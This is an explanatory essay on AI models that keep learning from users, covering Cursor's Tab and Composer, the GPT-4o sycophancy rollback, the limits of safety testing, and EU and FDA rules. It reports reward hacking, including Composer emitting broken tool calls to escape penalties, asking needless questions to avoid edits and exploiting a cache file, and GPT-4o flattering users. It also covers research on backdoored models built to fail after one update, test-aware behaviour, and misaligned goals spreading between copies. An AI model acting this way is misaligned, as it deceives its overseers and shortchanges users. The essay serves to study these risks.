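Tab's outcome signal is whether the user accepts a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, then

expected reward of showing it = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

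The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update, so 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time. Cursor collects fresh data for every update because its training method gives an unbiased gradient only from suggestions that the current version generated.

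The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70.

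When Tab shows no suggestion, Cursor doesn't find out whether the user would have accepted one. If Tab has learned to withhold suggestions that users would accept, it needs some exploration to correct the error, as in the earlier bandit example.

### Five hours from reaction to release

Composer learns most of its skills before users try it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes training on simulated coding sessions, with several attempts at each prompt and no prompt used twice. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, explains that Cursor can't start with real users because they wouldn't use a bad model and so would give no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs part of the training infrastructure, adds that a simulated task can be attempted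 16 or 128 times, but a user's request produces only one attempt, so GRPO has no group of attempts to compare.

Simulation has its own weakness. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), write that it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. They therefore continue training on real sessions, in a cycle of about five hours:

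1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

Cursor has not published the reward. Cassano says only that it uses signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around the model, and the reward may resemble them. One is the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the codebase after fixed periods. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next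 feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Even then, Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and need large batches to make progress. They expect older data to make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

The test suites in step 4 include CursorBench, which uses tasks from Cursor engineers' sessions. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Naman Jain (2026) explains that Cursor also runs experiments on live traffic because some code looks correct to a grader but is worse for a developer to work with.

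### The published improvement

Jackson and colleagues report A/B tests of Composer 1.5, in which different users got different versions at the same time. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The tests ran in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user.

Jackson and colleagues do not say which version they used for comparison, how many users took part, how long the test ran or how uncertain the figures are. They also do not say whether anything else differed between the versions. This matters especially for latency, which faster servers would also reduce.

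The changes in user behavior are small. If the percentages are relative and 10% of messages showed dissatisfaction before, about 9.7% would show it after the change, or three fewer per 1,000 messages. The test would need about 72,000 independent messages in each group for that difference to be twice its standard error. A product that collects billions of tokens every few hours could reach that number quickly, so chance is probably a smaller concern than the choice of metrics, particularly if the same reactions were also used in the reward.

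### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the structured text an agent writes to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and those failures never earned a negative reward.

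Discarding these examples could produce the habit even though broken calls received no direct reward. An update that makes failed attempts less probable makes the alternatives more probable, including broken calls, and no update then made broken calls less probable. Cursor corrected this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't report how they found the problem, but Heule and Katz describe alerts for unusual rises in each model's tool errors, which might reveal a habit like this.

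Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate.

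They do not explain the quirk, but it could arise if training compares each edit with the model's own average. Suppose Composer makes equal numbers of edits with success rates of 90%, 70% and 50%, and training favors edits that do better than average. The average is 70%, so Composer learns to ask questions instead of making the 50% edits. The average then rises to 80%, so it learns to stop making the 70% edits too. Tab's simplified reward avoids this because its threshold stays at 25%.

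A model can also improve a published metric by avoiding risky edits. Suppose 70 of every 100 edits are easy and 90% of them persist, while the other 30 are risky and 50% persist, so 78% persist overall. If the model replaces half the risky edits with questions, 83% of the remaining edits persist, even though none of them is better than before. Users might complain about the extra questions, so the rate of dissatisfied follow-ups is a useful check on this metric. An operator should also track how often the agent acts, because it could become too cautious, like the agent that almost stopped trading on prediction markets.

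Tests before release could miss a model that edits too little. One of Cursor's tests for Composer 2 checks whether the model refrains from editing when the user has only asked a question, and such a model would do well on it. To catch the problem, tests must include requests that are clear but hard to carry out.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users object when their work doesn't get done, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. This is an advantage only if the objection reaches someone who can act on it. The reward did not penalize either shortcut, so people had to notice the problem and fix the reward.

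### Other developers' accounts

AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), an article based on a talk by Ronak Malde, describes a similar arrangement. Malde is the founder of Trajectory, which helps other companies improve their agents from records of real use. He calls the current stage "pseudo-continual learning" because the data arrives continually but training still runs in offline batches, after which the developer uploads the model again. He thinks a complete solution is still far away.

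Malde favors self-distillation, in which the same model acts as both student and teacher but only the teacher sees a hint, because it can learn from a single attempt. But training became unstable at around 120 billion parameters on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls. As the student's attempt moved further from what the teacher would have done, constant correction made words such as "wait" and "but" more probable, and the model kept reconsidering instead of making progress. Trajectory responded by weighting each step in training according to how much the teacher and student disagree.

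A hint can also reveal too much. Mirtaheri and colleagues suspected a similar cause when SDPO failed to restore checking. If the hint states that a user can't log in because an access token has expired, the student may learn to skip the investigation. Trajectory uses a language model to rewrite the hint as advice to inspect the logs. Malde reports that training a model with 120 billion weights using these remedies worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of long tasks, but he gives no scores.

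Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more local use of hints in training the next version of its agent. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the software inserts a list of available tools at that point and trains the model, on that turn only, toward the predictions it makes with that list in view. One mistake among hundreds of calls would barely change the final reward. Cursor also found the model taking new shortcuts in simulated tasks. In a task that required rebuilding a deleted function, the model recovered part of the definition from a leftover cache file. Automated monitoring helped Cursor find this. The announcement gives no new figures for learning from users.

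Other developers use feedback in slower or less direct ways. GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* reports several major updates to a model comparable to Tab and attributes part of the improvement to reinforcement learning. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that the company's own staff noticed the model overthinking and checking its work too much when they used it.

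### When users approved of flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

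OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and several other changes, including some to memory and the freshness of the data, had each looked beneficial separately but may have caused the problem in combination. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, but it doesn't estimate by how much. A few days earlier, in a shorter account called *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

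A useful signal can cause this kind of harm if it gets too much weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 0.3 lower on user ratings. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.10. At 40% the two answers tie, and at 50% the flattering one leads by 0.05.

Before release, OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve.

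OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so this failure did not depend on rapid retraining. Human review did not prevent the failure, but OpenAI could reverse the update because it had kept the old version.

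Cursor has an advantage over a general chatbot because it can observe what programmers do with the code it generates. Programmers will usually fix or remove a faulty function before long, even if the assistant flattered them. But when a language model rates a user's satisfaction from their reply, the rating again depends partly on whether the user is pleased.

### Large batches and delayed release

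The table compares these systems with the strict protocol.

| System | Data behind an update | Time between releases | Checks before users get the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict single pass | One task | One task | None |
| Tab | Suggestions from up to 2 hours of use | 1.5 to 2 hours | Not reported |
| Composer | Billions of tokens from user sessions | About 5 hours | Test suites |
| GPT-4o update | User ratings combined with other rewards | Months | Offline tests, expert testers, safety tests and an A/B test |

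Composer's training is close to the strict protocol in how it uses each interaction. Each user request produces one attempt, and because training is nearly on-policy, that attempt can be reused very little. Cursor does not need a large replay buffer because it has so many fresh attempts. The training differs from the strict protocol because Cursor combines many users' reactions before each update, which reduces the effect of any one mistaken reaction, and tests the result before release.

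The cycle also resembles score-then-update evaluation on a larger scale, since the reactions to each version measure its performance before they become training data. But comparing one batch with the next can be misleading, because each covers only five hours of the day, and successive batches may come from different countries and contain different kinds of work. An A/B test avoids this problem by comparing versions over the same period.

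Future products may have less data for each update. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before a user responds, which would make feedback rarer but more informative. They are also exploring versions for particular organizations. If an organization supplied a thousandth of Cursor's traffic, collecting the same amount of data for each update would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months. Its version would need smaller batches, more reuse of old attempts or more information from each attempt. It would also face the problems studied in simulated deployments.

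### What company reports leave open

No outside group has repeated Cursor's experiments on its users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) comes closest, reproducing the general method behind Tab with a language model as the judge instead of real people. Training on 3,000 code samples raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. A 32-billion-weight model from the same family scored 6.5 without this training. But RLinf used a language-model judge for both training and testing, so the gain may partly reflect the judge's biases. The experiment shows that the training method can work with one response per prompt, but not how well it works with human reactions.

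Companies also choose which results to publish. Jackson and colleagues report three metrics, all of which improved, but no results on security flaws in the code, forgotten skills or refusal of harmful requests. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5, but the *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes the gain to further pretraining and simulated reinforcement learning, so it is not evidence about the effects of retraining on users' reactions.

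Feedback given within an hour is weak evidence of whether code will still be easy to maintain a year later. Dissatisfied users may also leave, which removes their reactions from later data. Average satisfaction could then rise even if the model had become worse for the people who left.

The evidence also doesn't rule out slow drift. Jackson and colleagues describe checking whether a new version is worse than the one before it, but they give no long-run comparison with a fixed earlier version. Suppose a skill declines by 0.1 percentage points with each release, too little for an ordinary test to detect. With a release every five hours, it would fall by 10 points in about three weeks, or 100 releases.

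## Testing and regulating a model that keeps changing

Developers usually test a model for safety before release and rely on the results until the next version. If the model learns from its users in the meantime, those results may describe a model that no longer exists. Fazl Barez makes this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). It has three premises:

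1. A safety test describes the weights that the testers examined.
2. A model that updates itself soon has different weights.
3. Results for one set of weights support claims about another only if we know that the updates between them preserved the tested property.

If nobody knows this about the updates, the test has expired.

### Checking the premises

A model's test results depend on its system prompt, tools and any stored notes as well as its weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues therefore also count learning within a conversation and learning through stored notes as forms of continual learning. Test results can become outdated even when an agent's weights are frozen, as with the agents described earlier that became less safe after collecting notes on harmless tasks.

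New weights also don't always change a model's behavior, and how soon new weights arrive depends on the product. Barez writes that continual learning at scale has not reached frontier models and is probably far off. Cursor's Composer is an intermediate case, because its weights change often but users only get a fixed version that has passed Cursor's release tests.

The third premise is too strong if "know" means having proof. Nobody can prove that a frozen model is safe either, since testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. An old test result becomes weaker evidence as updates accumulate, which Barez compares to a half-life. He imagines a coding assistant that learns from security researchers and gets better at exploiting software flaws. It may also learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, and so refuse less often. Or it may learn to recognize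 tests and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use.

These scenarios are hypothetical, but the experiments described earlier show that a model's safety can improve or decline as the model changes. Self-training on harmless programming tasks gradually made models less safe, while a stream of attacks made another model better at following its operator's rules. An operator who doesn't retest can't tell whether an old test result now overstates or understates the model's safety.

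### Testing every version

The operator could save a copy of the model after each update and test it before release. One release every five hours would produce about 1,750 versions a year. Suppose the operator tests 50 safety properties and wants to notice when a failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. As calculated earlier, this takes about 1,200 attempts per property, so each version needs 60,000 test responses. At one cent per response, including automated grading, the tests would cost about $1 million a year, which a large company could easily afford.

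Limiting false alarms requires more attempts per test. If each of the 50 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, 92% of harmless releases will fail at least one. To limit false alarms to one a year, the operator would have to ignore any rise smaller than about 4.2 standard errors. Detecting a rise of a given size would then take more than four times as many attempts as with a threshold of two standard errors.

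Human testing is a bigger obstacle. If experts spent 100 hours on each version, Cursor would need almost 90 of them working full time. A two-week review would finish after 67 newer versions had come out. Automated tests can keep up with that pace, but slow expert testing can cover only a few versions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every update would be ideal, but consider it infeasible when a system adapts often and separately to each user. Testing separate versions for 1,000 organizations would raise the $1 million in the example to $1 billion. A model that updated after every task would need 60,000 test responses for each response to a user.

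Barez adds that constant testing could teach the model to pass tests instead of being safe. The operator can easily keep the model from learning directly from the tests by testing a frozen copy and never training on the test conversations. But repeatedly rejecting versions that fail the same tests may still select for ones that are better at those tests than at staying safe in general. Regularly replacing some of the questions would reduce this problem.

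### Models built to fail after one update

Testing only before an update is much weaker. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that it can miss even extreme changes if the tests are black-box, meaning that the tester sees only the model's answers to prompts. They show that for any forbidden answer and any update data, apart from some special cases of data, there is a model that answers every prompt exactly as a safe model does but gives the forbidden answer after one gradient update on that data. No black-box test of the original model can rule this out, however many prompts it includes.

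The proof works because different weights can produce the same answers but respond differently to training. For example, a model might multiply its input by two weights in turn. One version has weights 1 and 1, and another has weights 10 and 0.1, so both return every input unchanged. Each version then takes one training step of size 0.01 on an example where the input is 1 and the correct answer is 2, with half the squared error as the loss. The first version's weights become 1.01 and 1.01, and it returns 1.02 for an input of 1. The second version's weights become 10.001 and 0.2, and it returns 2.00 for the same input.

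In this tiny model, an update changes the answers to all inputs in the same proportion. A network with more weights than it needs can hide a change that affects only chosen prompts. Bakman and colleagues prove that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide may grow in proportion to its surplus weights.

The proof uses hidden weights chosen for a particular update, so it doesn't show that any one model will misbehave after every possible update. A tester can also apply the update to a copy of the model and test the copy before release. The theorem therefore undermines predictions based on tests run before an update, but not tests of the updated model itself. There is no time for those tests if each update goes into use immediately.

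Bakman and colleagues then built language models with this weakness from Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Their training rewarded good behavior with the current weights and bad behavior with the weights the model would have after one update on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. They did this for three kinds of misbehavior: answering harmful requests, giving dishonest answers and revealing private facts about invented authors. The table shows the results for the altered Llama models after one update on different data:

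| Data used for the update | Safe responses to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Score for recalling private facts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0 |
| The 32 examples used in training | 8.5% | 6.2% | 1 |
| Other examples from the same dataset | 9.4% | 8.1% | 1 |
| A different instruction dataset | 22.3% | 52.6% | 1 |
| Mathematics problems | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0 |

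The altered models passed the standard tests before the update, and most updates on similar data triggered the misbehavior, but updates on mathematics problems had little effect. The method also failed with a step size of 0.00001, a tenth of the one in the table. The models trained for that step size scored badly on the safety test before the update and hardly changed after it.

In a separate experiment, Bakman and colleagues hid random sequences in LoRA adapters of different sizes. The number of sequences that an adapter could conceal before an update and reveal afterward grew roughly in line with its size, as the theorem predicts.

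These experiments show that such models are possible, but not how common they are. Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained the models to misbehave and don't claim that ordinary training produces the same weakness. The unaltered Llama model's safety scores barely changed after any of the updates, but the unaltered Mistral model's share of safe responses on one benchmark fell from 85.2% to 78.6% after a single update on mathematics problems. That loss was much smaller than in the altered models, but a developer would want to know about it. Deliberate sabotage is most plausible when a company starts with weights from a supplier it doesn't trust.

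### Goals that change or spread after release

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers how harmful behavior could arise without sabotage. It is part of *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a series by the research group Aether. Before release, a developer can choose training tasks and remove those that reward bad behavior. After release, the model trains on the work it does, which nobody has selected for safety. The essay compares this to human jobs, where people who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time and salespeople may become more manipulative.

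The difference in control is real but easy to exaggerate. OpenAI fully controlled the training that made GPT-4o sycophantic and still missed the problem. A developer can also keep adding its own safety examples to the training data after release, as the essay suggests.

The essay also predicts that agents will reflect on conflicting goals and save their conclusions, which would influence later work. If many copies of a model share notes or weight updates, a goal that develops in one copy could spread to the others. Goals that involve gaining influence may spread most easily because they give a copy a reason to pass them on. These arguments are about future systems, and the essay notes that other researchers doubt whether agents will reflect on their highest goals at all.

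Sharing can also weaken other safeguards. An agent that learns from a monitor's scores of its outputs is in effect training to get past the monitor. Developers sometimes remove dangerous material from a model's original training data, but an attacker could teach that material to a learning agent in a series of pieces that each look harmless.

Learning after release could help alignment too. If developers see an agent mishandle a new situation, they could correct it quickly through further training. If the agent keeps notes in ordinary language, they could inspect what it has learned. An agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them better, if it is honest. However, according to the essay, methods that teach skills effectively may not teach good values equally well.

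Misbehavior can also spread without any change to the weights. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model could develop dangerous goals in rare situations that testers never create, then pass them to other copies through shared code, the internet or tampering with the servers they run on. Of the company reports Redwood reviewed, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed this risk in any depth. The documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not.

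Redwood Research largely agreed with Anthropic's analysis but noted that Anthropic's overall risk assessment never referred back to it. Anthropic had relied partly on Mythos being too poor at stealthy long-term planning to spread its goals unnoticed. Redwood considered this argument reasonable at the time but expected it to stop being true soon. It wants companies to assess whether a model's motives will remain stable throughout deployment instead of assuming they will.

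### Limits on drift

Barez proposes keeping a learning model within a measured distance of the version that passed its tests, and testing again if it moves too far. Distance between weights would be a poor measure. In the two-weight example, changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1 is a large move but leaves every answer the same. The much smaller move from 10 and 0.1 to 10.001 and 0.2 roughly doubles every answer.

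Divergence between the models' answers is more useful. The bound from the discussion of forgetting, √(*H* × *D* ÷ 2), also limits how much a failure rate can rise. To guarantee a rise of at most 1 percentage point for responses of up to 200 tokens, the operator must keep the average divergence at or below 0.000001 per token. So strict a limit would probably prevent most useful learning, although the actual rise is usually far below the worst case. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of prompts on which the operator measured the divergence. A looser limit could still serve as an alarm.

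Developers already penalize divergence during training, but Luo and colleagues found that penalizing it on the current task did not prevent forgetting. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, another essay in the Aether series, proposes limiting divergence while the model writes. If the updated model's answer diverged too far from what the tested version would have written, the tested version would take over. The essay offers this as a research idea and reports no results.

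Pacchiardi and colleagues want to predict how a system will drift. Testers would run many copies of it through long simulated histories, pause learning at intervals to test each copy, and train a monitor to forecast how future experience will change the system. After deployment, the operator would pause or reverse learning when the forecasts became unreliable. The method could fail if tiny differences in experience lead to very different behavior, or if the simulations never produce a harmful pattern that can arise in real use. Testers could confirm the first problem by finding one pair of nearly identical histories that lead to very different behavior, but they could not rule it out with any number of simulations.

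One suggested remedy is an update rule that brings models with different histories closer together. If each update multiplied the difference between two models by 0.9, about 90% of it would disappear after 22 updates on the same data. The system would be more predictable, but it would also lose most of what it had learned from earlier experience.

### Update logs and separate parts

A log of updates would help an operator find out which experience changed a model's behavior. *SoftModel* (2026), which describes a network that grows while in use, reports experiments with a form of this, audit trails for individual decisions. Those experiments don't show that a log would explain changes in a large language model, where thousands of users may each contribute a little to a single change.

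Storage is manageable if the log doesn't contain a full copy after every task. An adapter with 80 million weights takes up 160 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving it after each of a million tasks would take 160 terabytes, but saving it after every thousandth task would take 160 gigabytes. The operator could then reconstruct the versions in between by repeating the training, if it had kept the users' data and the exact order of the updates. Keeping that data may conflict with promises to delete conversations.

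Barez also proposes separating the parts of a model that keep it safe from the parts that learn. Existing models aren't divided this way, because the weights that produce refusals also have other functions. The fine-tuning experiments showed that training only a LoRA adapter doesn't solve this. A separate filter that never learns is easier to protect. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect filters to remain useful against clearly harmful outputs but to miss new abilities and tendencies.

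Barez also suggests checking whether the internal features that produce refusals survive each batch of updates. If researchers could identify 50 such features, checking them with software could be much faster than testing thousands of prompts, and might reveal damage before the model's behavior changed. He acknowledges that nobody yet has mature tools for tracking these features through training.

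### Staged release and rollback

Companies already test new versions before release and withdraw bad ones, as Cursor and OpenAI have done. An operator can also give a new version to a small share of users first. If a serious failure occurs once in 10,000 requests, a trial of 30,000 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one such failure, though somebody still has to recognize it.

Some failures show up too late for rollback to undo them fully. If a security flaw in generated code goes unnoticed for two weeks, a five-hour release cycle will have built 67 more versions on top of the one that first produced it. Restoring the old weights then discards two weeks of learning and doesn't fix code that customers have already installed. Rollback therefore works best for obvious failures and for actions that people can still reverse.

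*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends storing memory as plain text that people can read, edit and remove. This allows the selective repairs described earlier but gives up whatever benefits come from changing the weights.

### European rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act has special provisions for high-risk systems that continue to learn. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and software that screens job applicants. A general coding assistant would not normally be considered high-risk.

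Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, and to mitigate any loops that remain. The retraining examples in performative prediction show why such loops matter. The article doesn't ban frequent updates, but a provider that updates a model after every task would need safeguards that work just as fast.

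Article 43(4) of the Act, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a system that undergoes a "substantial modification" to have a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Changes through continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that the first assessment must cover those changes.

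Whether the exception applies depends on what changes, not how often. A provider could plausibly use it for a model that adjusts one decision threshold after every task, within fixed limits and with known effects on performance. It seems much less likely to cover a language model that learns whatever its users teach it. The provider could describe the training method in advance, but Article 43(4) refers to changes in the system and its performance, and nobody could specify those changes. If each update counted as a substantial modification, the model would need a new assessment after every task, which would make this kind of learning impossible in practice.

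The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The postponement doesn't include the part of the Act containing Article 43, so that article formally applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026, but it can have little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

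Most systems already on the market by then will come under these requirements only if their designs later change significantly. The provision leaves open whether learning from users counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a model released before the deadline could keep learning for years without meeting the requirements.

### American rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows something similar for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

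The FDA's guidance allows automatic updates and versions that adapt to a particular hospital, but it expects a manufacturer's plan to cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. A plan might let a scan-reading program retrain on new images if it still detects at least 90% of tumors in a fixed set of 1,000 scans with known tumors. The standard error would be about 1 percentage point, so the plan would need some margin above 90%. The manufacturer would also have to replace the scans occasionally to keep the program from adapting to them.

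Such a program could even update after every scan, if each new version passed the test before a doctor used it. A strict single pass would not meet this condition because the next patient would get the new weights immediately. An open-ended assistant would also be harder to test because its manufacturer couldn't list in advance what users might teach it. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an earlier recommendation to run standard tests on medical devices while they learn. They think this is workable for a system with a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general-purpose model that learns separately from each user.
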